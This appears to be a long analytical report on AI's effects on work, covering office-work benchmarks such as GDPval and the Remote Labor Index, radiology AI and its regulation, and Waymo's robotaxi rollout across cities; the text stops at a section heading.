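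The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to find users and that people are not getting apps better suited to them. The second conclusion seems too strong, because the number of apps that find users can grow even as their share falls. For example, if monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000, the number with at least ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 11,200.

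Use may have stayed flat because the new apps are poor, or because people have little time and struggle to find good ones. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between the two. App stores also leave out most of the software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, including the product of the company He and colleagues studied, so demand for extra code may be higher for that software than the download figures suggest.

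## Office work outside software

Most office work can't be checked automatically the way code can, so tests of how well AI does it rely on human judges. Two such tests appeared in 2025, with very different results. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model matched or beat experienced professionals in almost half of the comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects, the best system completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably.

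### Models against professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) takes its test occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the highest total wages, leaving out any in which less than 60% of the work is digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, such as compliance officers, film editors and estate agents, earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

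Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own past work, 30 for each occupation. Each task has a request, often with files to work from, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that the professional made in response. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes one task in which the model plays a police firearms trainer who has to write the chief a report on buying new rifles.

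For the main results, other experts from the same occupation compared human and model work on 220 of the tasks. They read the request and ranked the unlabeled work, which took more than an hour per comparison. Some could probably still guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a win partly reflects the grader's taste.

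Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. According to Transformer, graders usually preferred both models' work to the professionals' in software development, but not in all other knowledge work. The strongest models nearly matched the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but in some sectors every model did badly. The leading coding models could therefore do a good deal of other office work, but the scores don't show how much of that ability came from learning to code.

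Scores have since risen, with the top model winning or tying about 74% of its comparisons in updated GDPval results. Newer tests cover longer assignments and business workflows. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra at 69% on its version of a workflow benchmark from the software company Zapier, compared with 60% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of long knowledge-work assignments, Astra led Sol by about 90 Elo points, which normally means winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Astra's analysis was better than Sol's, but its presentation was worse.

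*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of progress across a much larger set of tasks. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on over 6,000 text tasks. Abilities mostly improved steadily and broadly, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks. Such broad progress is expected given the general factor in benchmark scores and, like that factor, is only weak evidence of transfer.

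### The time spent checking

A model that does half of its tasks well doesn't halve the work, because somebody has to find out which half. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a task would take if an expert let the model try once, checked the result, and redid the whole task if the result was not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the expert's review time, w is the chance that the result is good enough, and H is the time the expert would need without AI. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. With GPT-5, the expert would be only 1.12 times as fast as without AI.

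| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, ignoring review | Speed-up with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-4o made the work slower because it succeeded too rarely to make up for the time spent checking its output. A model as fast as GPT-5, with the same review time, would need a win rate of about 28% to save any time. At 74%, it would make the work 1.8 times as fast. Even a model that always succeeded would make it only 3.6 times as fast, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on review.

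The formula is too harsh in treating every output that loses to a professional's as useless. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic and the rest as usable. In 23% of cases, they preferred the model's version.

However, the formula leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. The experts called about 3% of GPT-5's losses catastrophic, or slightly under 2% of all its work. This category includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. GPT-5 saved about 44 minutes per task, so if reviewers caught none of these mistakes, the saving would disappear once each mistake cost more than an expert's pay for about 40 hours. A mistake could easily cost more than that in fields where a single error can lead to a lawsuit or an injury.

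### Complete projects for a client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is built from jobs that people had already done. The researchers bought most of the material from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote work. Each of the 240 projects includes a brief, the files needed for the job and the freelancer's finished product. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The index excludes physical work, work that requires talking to the client, and work that takes a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking.

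Human evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's and pass it if it satisfies the brief at least as well and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on six of 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 passed on four.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* sorts failed projects by type of fault, and some projects had more than one. About 46% of the failures were poor-quality work, such as childlike drawings, and 36% were incomplete, such as a video that stopped early. Another 18% had file problems, and 15% had parts that did not match, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

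By mid-2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 achieved this score, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Better models explain only part of the increase, because the newer agents also had more resources. The spending limit rose from $30 per project in the launch tests to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their work and sent it back for revision. A project that used Fable 5's whole budget would cost three-quarters as much as the median freelance job, which cost $200.

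The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It calibrated the judge using older models, but the judge's success rate for GPT-5.5 was 17.9%, almost three times the rate found by the human evaluators. Asked to design a bathroom in one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to see the problem. Reliable automatic grading is one reason RL has worked well for coding, so the lack of it probably makes this kind of work harder to train for as well as harder to test.

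### Why the early scores were so far apart

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Four differences between the tests could explain this gap, though some explain it more convincingly than others.

GDPval requests give detailed context, including where to find figures in the files and how to format the result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. The freelance briefs also contain enough information to complete the job. This context is a good reason to doubt that models would score as well on either kind of task in an ordinary office, but it does less to explain why one score is so much lower than the other.

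The freelance projects are also longer, with a median of 11.5 hours compared with 5 for the graded GDPval tasks, but length alone can't explain much of the gap. On GDPval, win rates fell steadily with the time a professional needed. But on the Remote Labor Index, the newer models did no worse on long projects than on short ones. They finished some jobs that take people hours but couldn't do some quick ones, such as transcribing music.

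Differences in grading probably don't explain the gap, even though a client's acceptance sounds like a higher standard than a comparison with a peer. Based on the second look at GPT-5's losses, its GDPval score would have been about 82% if everything the experts considered usable had counted as a success, which would have made the gap even wider. A paying client may be stricter than those experts, but probably not by enough to reduce 82% to 2%.

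GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also test different kinds of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects call for animation, architectural drawings or 3D models, which require an agent to operate specialised programs. The few early successes on the Remote Labor Index were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to GDPval for accountants and to the Remote Labor Index for architects. Brand and Burnham expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both benchmarks rise.

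### Ten steps at 95%

A whole project can also fail because one file is missing. Suppose an agent prepares a sales report in ten steps, from downloading the figures to emailing the finished document, and has a 95% chance of getting each step right. If the steps are independent and any error spoils the report, the chance of a correct report is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

| Success at each step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
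|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |

Small improvements at each step therefore make a large difference to the overall result. If a reviewer caught and fixed half of the errors at each step, the 60% would rise to 78%. This may partly explain why adding a critic improved results on the freelance projects.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. An agent that can't use a 3D program will fail at every step that needs it, while one that can may complete them all. This would help explain why longer freelance projects were no harder. The calculation shows why a high score on single steps is not enough, but multiplying those scores would be a poor way to forecast results on whole jobs.

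### Effects on people at work

Neither benchmark measures what happens when an employee works with AI on the job. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let the researchers compare workers who had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could use or ignore. It raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

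An experiment with consultants had more mixed results. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and let some of them use GPT-4. On 18 product-development tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher than the work of those without it. The researchers also set a business case that looked just as typical of consulting work but was designed to be too difficult for GPT-4. It required combining figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews, and consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

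Both studies used models that are now far out of date, and a current model might well solve the business case. The gains and losses they measured are therefore not good estimates for today's models. The finding that skilled professionals could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong is still a useful warning, because the savings in the GDPval calculation depend on reviewers catching such errors.

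In a more recent working paper, described in SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), Siddiq and Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, which is modest given how much the models improved over those years. Education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while price became a better one. Demand may also be moving towards different work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects.

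### Where people use Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with Claude, based on automatic classification of their conversations. In the June 2026 edition, computer and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage but 4% of American jobs (Anthropic, 2026). Management tasks make up 4% of sessions, while managers hold 7% of jobs.

People also use Claude for much ordinary office work. In the chat product and in Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks, about a third of conversations produce written work such as documents and presentations, and about a sixth produce code or other technical work. These figures exclude Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A document or report is the most common result of work conversations in the two products, at 20%.

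Test scores alone do not explain why computing's share of AI use in the index is more than seven times its share of employment. In 2025, the best models were already close to parity with professionals in some other sectors, and much of that work is also done on a computer. Programmers may have started using AI earlier, or they may benefit more because tests can check code quickly, while an expert takes two hours to review a report. The index cannot separate these causes.

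The index classifies sessions by task, so an accountant who builds a small website adds to the computing share. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey, far above the share of sessions on management, which suggests that they often use Claude for other things. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) finds that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation and come to use it regularly for some of them.

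Anthropic's data omit offices that use ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot instead of Claude, and Claude's strength in coding attracts programmers, so the index probably overstates coding's share of all AI use. The survey is also biased, since the roughly 9,700 people in its linked sample chose to respond and had at least five recent sessions, and only 12% were women. Anthropic's figures are good evidence of what Claude's customers do with it, but estimating how many accountants or lawyers use AI requires a survey that also includes people who don't use it.

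## Radiology

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical scans. Much of their work starts with a digital image and a definite question, so radiology looked like an early candidate for automation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* Ten years later, AI matches or beats radiologists at some narrow tasks but trails them on difficult cases, and hospitals still can't find enough radiologists.

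### The forecast and the job market

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since the forecast, according to an economist cited in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 a recruitment platform counted 7,469 vacancies, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Young doctors are still entering the field despite Hinton's advice. American hospitals offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2026 and filled 97.6% of them, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026).

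Britain also has a shortage of radiologists, which the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts at 32%, or 2,313 full-time consultants. Over five years the number of complex scans grew by 5.9% a year and the workforce by 3.9%. The college represents radiologists and has an interest in a large estimate, but every department in the country answered its survey.

Hinton now calls his forecast "way early" and gives two reasons, quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026). Cheaper and faster reading led hospitals to do more scans, so they did not need fewer radiologists. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulting on the hardest, according to Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities?* (2026).

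There is little evidence for the first reason. American radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, but the population was also ageing and more people had health insurance. The British census attributes much of the growth there to ageing and to clinical guidelines that call for more imaging. Nobody has measured how much of the growth AI caused.

The second reason is that radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of an article by the researcher Deena Mousa. They spend the rest on things like talking to patients, teaching and administration. By Amdahl's law, software that halved reading time would make a radiologist 1.22 times as productive, and software that made reading instant would make them 1.56 times as productive.

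Growth in scanning can offset a gain of that size. Suppose a department does 100 hours of work, 36 of them reading scans, and AI halves the reading time per scan while the number of scans rises by 25%. Reading then takes 22.5 hours. The total is 102.5 hours, slightly more than before AI, if the other work grows in step with the scans, and 86.5 hours if it doesn't grow.

Townhall cites a popular projection that the number of American radiologists will grow by about 26% in the coming decades, but this is not a forecast of how AI will affect the job. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* explains that the projection assumes a constant number of trainees, and that its inputs include population growth, ageing and the rate at which radiologists leave.

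### How a narrow tool learns, and why it can fail elsewhere

Most imaging tools do one job. To build one that detects pneumonia, developers collect chest X-rays and label each as showing pneumonia or not, often by extracting the diagnosis from the radiologist's written report. They then train a neural network, adjusting its parameters until its predictions match the labels. Finally, they choose a threshold above which the tool raises an alert, and test it on X-rays they had set aside. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a tool released in 2017 that was trained this way on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, so Hinton's forecast came true for that one task within a year.

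The X-rays set aside for testing usually come from the same hospitals as the training X-rays. At another hospital, a different scanner may produce brighter or sharper images, which can raise the model's scores for healthy patients above the alert threshold. The patients may also be older or sicker, or have conditions that were rare in the training data.

A tool can become less useful when disease rates change, even if it reads images as well as before. Suppose a tool catches 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without pneumonia. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia, it raises 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones. In a clinic where 10 of every 1,000 have it, the tool raises 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones. The share of alerts that are correct falls from 50% to about 8%.

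The network may also learn a shortcut, meaning a feature of the image that accompanies the disease in the training data but is medically unrelated to it. In a classic demonstration published in 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia using X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC (a measure of ranking accuracy) was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

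About a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and networks could identify an image's institution almost perfectly. Ranking patients by institution alone would have given an AUROC of 0.861. Much of the first score may therefore have come from recognising the institution.

Zech's network is old, but the problem persists. Mousa's more recent review found that tools can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at hospitals that didn't supply their training data. That is the worst case, not the average, so buyers still need to test a tool on their own patients.

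### General models on difficult cases

Chatbots such as GPT-5 and Gemini are not built as radiology tools, so their skill with scans is a better test of transfer between domains. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), from Ashoka University in India, tests them on cases that radiologists find hard. The first version had 50 cases. The table gives results from Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

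| Who took the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Specialist radiologists | 83% |
| Radiology trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5, best model in September 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web version, November 2025 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, average of three runs at high effort | 57% |

A gain of more than 20 points in two months is large. Gemini's lead over trainees, 51% to 45%, is less secure because it amounts to three cases, and Gemini's three high-effort runs ranged from 26 to 30 points out of 50. Gemini solved an appendicitis case that GPT-5 had missed. GPT-5 failed to find the appendix and diagnosed a different bowel disorder, while Gemini located the appendix and ruled out the alternatives.

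The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the second version, which has 200 cases and a different scoring rule. Each answer includes a confidence level. Confident answers earn full points if correct and lose the same number if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

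Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists on accuracy alone, so the scoring rule accounts for much of the remaining gap. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 10, and a pass scores zero. A model that answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right scores 1,200 − 800 = 400. A model that answers only 120, gets 100 right and passes on the other 80 scores 1,000 − 200 = 800, despite solving fewer cases. The second model is more useful in a hospital because a doctor knows which 80 scans to read.

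Models trained specifically for medicine did worse than the leading general ones. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence. The gap between the two groups suggests broad ability matters a lot in reading scans, but it isn't clean evidence of transfer, because the medical models are probably much smaller and outsiders don't know how many medical images the general models saw in training. The cases are harder than those in a normal day's work, so the scores don't measure how often a chatbot would misread a routine X-ray.

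### How a tool gets clearance in the United States

According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, 96% of the 1,247 AI devices on the Food and Drug Administration's list in July 2025 had reached the market through a process called 510(k). Such a device might, for example, look for bleeding in brain scans and move suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's queue.

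The company first states the intended use, including which patients and scans the tool is for and what the doctor does with the result. A tool that reorders a queue poses less risk than one that issues a diagnosis, because a radiologist will still read every scan. Weston notes in *Radiology* that the company then names an earlier device already on the market, usually another software product. It has to show that the new tool is "substantially equivalent" to that device, which broadly means as safe and effective for the same use. A tool with no suitable predecessor needs a more demanding route, called De Novo.

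The evidence the agency expects depends on what the company claims the tool can do. The maker of the bleeding detector would typically run it on stored scans with known diagnoses and report how many bleeds it caught and how many false alarms it raised. For a tool that guides the diagnosis itself, the agency often wants a study of doctors reading the same scans with and without it. The company doesn't normally have to show that patients do better, as the maker of a new drug would in a clinical trial. The agency aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers.

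Software changes more often than a scanner does, and a significant change can require a new application. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan lists future changes, such as retraining the detector on images from a new scanner, and the tests each change must pass. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

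FDA's *Medical Devices; Exemption From Premarket Notification* (2025) gives notice of a petition to exempt radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from 510(k) review. The agency has since refused the petition and prefers to handle updates through change control plans.

By the end of 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,451 AI devices, 1,104 of them for radiology, according to RT Medical's *Radiology Maintains Dominant Position in Medical AI*. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts the total at 1,614 by September 2026 and radiology's share at 76%, which would be about 1,230 devices. The number of different products is probably smaller, because an upgraded version can have its own entry.

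Radiologists' use of AI lags far behind its availability. According to Mousa, only 48% of American radiologists used any AI in 2025, when more than 700 radiology tools were already available. In Britain, 75% of departments use AI and over half use it to help interpret images. Nearly three quarters of the departments using it for interpretation told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had made no difference to their workload.

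### A trial with 100,000 women

The best evidence that AI can reduce radiologists' work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

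Interim results showed a 44% cut in the reading workload and a 29% rise in cancers found, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If double reading means two readings per woman, a 44% cut leaves about 1.1 readings per woman, so only a small minority of the mammograms still had two readers. False alarms did not increase, since 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups got a correct all-clear, as epocrates reports.

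Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. If single reading had missed dangerous tumours, this number should have risen.

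The trial found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay (2026). It was designed to show that AI was not worse by more than a set margin, and it succeeded. With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates amount to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, so the 12% reduction that some reports credited to AI should be treated with caution. So should the 27% fall in aggressive interval cancers that Femtech Insider reports from the software's maker, because it rests on even fewer cases.

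MASAI is the only randomised trial of AI in breast screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. It tested one product in one country, and it reduced workload by removing second readings. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove.

Singh reports in *The Second Read That Happens Before You Press Send* that, in a large American study, general radiologists working with AI found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 mammograms and breast specialists with the same tools found 4.76, a difference too small to be meaningful. This suggests that AI could also help clinics that have no specialist. But both groups used AI, so the two rates alone can't show how much it contributed.

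### What limits use

FDA clearance is not holding back current AI tools. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand, and about half of American radiologists were not using any. Clearance could still hold back software that drafts whole reports, a use the British census describes as promising but still uncommon. The FDA is still consulting on how to evaluate generative AI devices. But without evidence of a finished product waiting for approval, we cannot attribute any delay to clearance.

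Payment rules are an obstacle to replacing radiologists in America. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let software interpret scans without a physician would lose that income. But the rule doesn't stop radiologists from using AI to read faster, and fees per scan would reward the extra speed. Britain doesn't have this rule, and AI has barely reduced workloads there either, so the rule can't be the main reason that tools already in use save so little time.

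Liability's effect on adoption is harder to assess. It is unclear who would be liable if software missed a diagnosis, and Dark Daily's *Radiologist Vacancies Remain High, Despite AI Advancements* lists this among the reasons for slow adoption. That is plausible, particularly for software working alone, but nobody seems to have measured how much it delays adoption.

The evidence points more strongly to how hospitals fit the tools into their work. If a radiologist reads the whole scan and then checks the software's output, AI adds a step. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, a Spanish radiologist said that AI makes more work than it removes, partly because it can mistake a nipple on a chest X-ray for a possible tumour. An interviewee in Issue Number One (2026) compared today's tools to early driverless cars, which needed twice as many people as an ordinary car.

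The Swedish programme avoided this by changing who reads what. Eric Topol, a physician, and Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher, argue in an editorial announced by RSNA (2025), a society of radiologists, that AI and radiologists should generally have clearly separate roles instead of both looking at everything. This division of work probably explains why a 44% saving was possible in Sweden while most British departments noticed no difference, although the two results also cover different kinds of scan. Even in a well-organised department, the other 64% of a radiologist's time would limit the saving.

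### Patients protected and patients kept waiting

Caution has clear benefits where software makes confident mistakes. Hospitals may not discover that a tool relies on a shortcut until somebody tests it at another site, but a radiologist who reads every scan can catch some of its errors in the meantime. That protection may weaken as doctors get used to AI. In a Polish study cited by The Decoder, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterward. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, but it is a reason to monitor doctors' skills as well as the software's accuracy.

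MASAI also shows a drawback of waiting for evidence. The workload results were published in 2023, but the interval-cancer results were not published until January 2026, because interval cancers take up to two years to appear. A screening programme that waited those two and a half years for the safety result went without a system that found 29% more cancers. The safety result supported adopting the system, but a programme that adopted it earlier could not have known that it would.

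In the rest of radiology, it is less clear that caution about AI keeps patients waiting. About four fifths of British radiology department heads know of patients whose condition worsened because staff shortages caused delays. Only one department in five says AI has reduced its workload, so buying more of the same tools would not help those patients much. Hiring more staff might, but 38% of departments had a recruitment freeze in 2025.

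## Robotaxis

Moving a robotaxi, or driverless taxi, to a new city is much like moving a radiology tool to a new hospital, because the streets, the weather and other drivers' habits are different. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that it served five cities in early November 2025 and 15 metropolitan areas a year later. Waymo's driving system clearly transfers between American cities, but the company still repeats a good deal of testing in each one and needs permits in some states.

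### What Waymo repeats in each city

Waymo starts each deployment with a map, which its cars use to keep track of their location (Wessling, 2025: *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*). The software then drives with a Waymo employee, called a specialist, behind the wheel. Waymo says in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) that it compares this driving with an established baseline, looks for local features that cause trouble, and adjusts the software where necessary.

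When Waymo is satisfied, it takes the specialist out of the car and gives rides to employees, then to invited members of the public, and finally to anyone with the app. WSOC-TV's *Specialists behind the wheel as Waymo tests driverless tech in Charlotte* (2026) reports that in Charlotte, North Carolina, specialists were still behind the wheel in July 2026 and employee rides were due next. To prepare, the company also has to set up depots and chargers and teach local emergency crews how to deal with its cars.

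Waymo claims that the local differences it has to work on are "becoming fewer with every city", but it gives no count. The company began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024, then opened four cities on one day in February 2026. This faster expansion fits the claim, but it could also come from having more cars and staff to prepare several cities at once, even if each city takes as much work as before.

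Waymo has barely driven passengers in snow. In November 2025 none of its service areas had regular heavy snowfall, although it had practised in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula. It has since launched the Ojai, a vehicle better equipped for snowy roads, and opened a service in Denver in September 2026. Waymo's first winter in Denver will be a much harder test of transfer than opening in another Texas city would be. Detroit is not among the 15 service areas, although Waymo began driving there on the same day as in San Diego and Las Vegas.

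### San Diego and five faster openings

The table compares six cities where Waymo was preparing a service in November 2025. Waymo mentioned no permits in its announcements for the Texas and Florida cities.

| City | Announcement | Driverless testing | Permission | First public riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami | Before November 2025 | From 18 November 2025 | None mentioned | January or February 2026 |
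| Dallas | Before November 2025 | Due within weeks of 18 November 2025 | None mentioned | February 2026 |
| Houston | By 18 November 2025 | Due within weeks of 18 November 2025 | None mentioned | February 2026 |
| San Antonio | By 18 November 2025 | Due within weeks of 18 November 2025 | None mentioned | February 2026 |
| Orlando | By 18 November 2025 | Due within weeks of 18 November 2025 | None mentioned | February 2026 |
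| San Diego | 3 November 2025 | From July 2026 | Driverless operation: 21 November 2025; fares: 14 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 |

Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) reports the February openings, and KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026) reports the San Diego opening. Miami's exact opening date is uncertain, but Waymo had promised to open there in 2026, and Liedtke of the Associated Press listed it among the existing markets in February.

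San Diego opened about six months after the others. In November 2025, Waymo was already taking specialists out of its Miami cars but had only just begun driving with them in San Diego, so California's fare permit, the obvious explanation, may not account for the whole delay.

Once the specialists were out of the cars, the rollout in San Diego was at least as fast as in the other cities. Its first public riders came within eight weeks, compared with six to 14 weeks in Miami and no more than 14 in the other four cities. The next stage, from invited riders to a service open to everyone, shortened much more. It took about eight months in San Antonio, but six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced the full opening of all three on 14 October.

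These stages depend on the number of cars and on customer support as well as on driving, so they are weak evidence that the software had less to learn. The length of testing with specialists would be a better measure. That testing lasted about eight months in San Diego, but Waymo's announcements for the other five cities don't include its start date.

### Two approvals in California

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge passengers for rides in them. The DMV approved Waymo's expansion to San Diego and other areas on 21 November 2025. On 28 January 2026, Waymo asked the CPUC to approve an updated passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders get help and how Waymo responds to emergencies.

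The CPUC suspended the request, first until 27 June and then until 25 September. This is routine, not a penalty. Insurance Journal explained during a similar suspension in 2024 that a request the CPUC has not approved within 30 days is suspended for up to 120 days, and that the commission can add another 180. Staff can approve the request at any time before the deadline, and existing services continue.

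On 1 May, staff asked Waymo how it prevents children from riding alone and protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo replied two weeks later. California approved the company's expansion across 18 counties on 14 August, according to Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026).

The next table compares this request with two earlier ones, using the dates in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

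| Expansion | From DMV approval to Waymo's filing | From filing to CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and part of the San Francisco Peninsula, 2024 | 8 days | 42 days |
| San José and nearby areas, 2025 | 9 days | 54 days |
| San Diego, Sacramento and wider regions, 2026 | 68 days | 198 days |

The latest request may have taken longer because it covered a new vehicle and a much larger territory. Protests are a less convincing explanation, because the 2024 request also drew protests and took only 42 days.

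The CPUC's 198-day review delayed the San Diego service by less than 198 days. The DMV's approval allowed Waymo to run driverless cars there from November 2025, but the company kept specialists behind the wheel until July 2026. If the CPUC had taken 54 days again, it would have approved the request on 23 March, more than three months before Waymo ran cars without specialists.

More work remained after the approval. In late August, a Waymo spokesperson said the company was still making sure that "the operations are in place to support riders", according to KGTV's *Waymo is here in San Diego*. Public rides began 18 days after the approval.

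Tampa is a useful comparison because the CPUC has no authority in Florida. Waymo announced the Tampa and San Diego services together in July, admitted the first riders to both on 1 September, and opened both to everyone on 14 October. If the review had delayed San Diego by months, Tampa would probably have opened well before it.

Waymo may still have slowed its preparations in San Diego because it expected a long review. In November 2025, it planned to welcome its first riders there in "mid-2026", according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, so the service started perhaps two months late. A permit delay of weeks is therefore plausible, but Waymo spent most of the time between announcement and opening on its own testing.

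The CPUC approved Waymo's service in Sacramento on the same day as in San Diego, but the company was still validating its technology in Sacramento, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo wins approval for drastic expansion in Los Angeles, Bay Area regions*. Riders there are clearly not waiting for regulatory approval.

### New York and London

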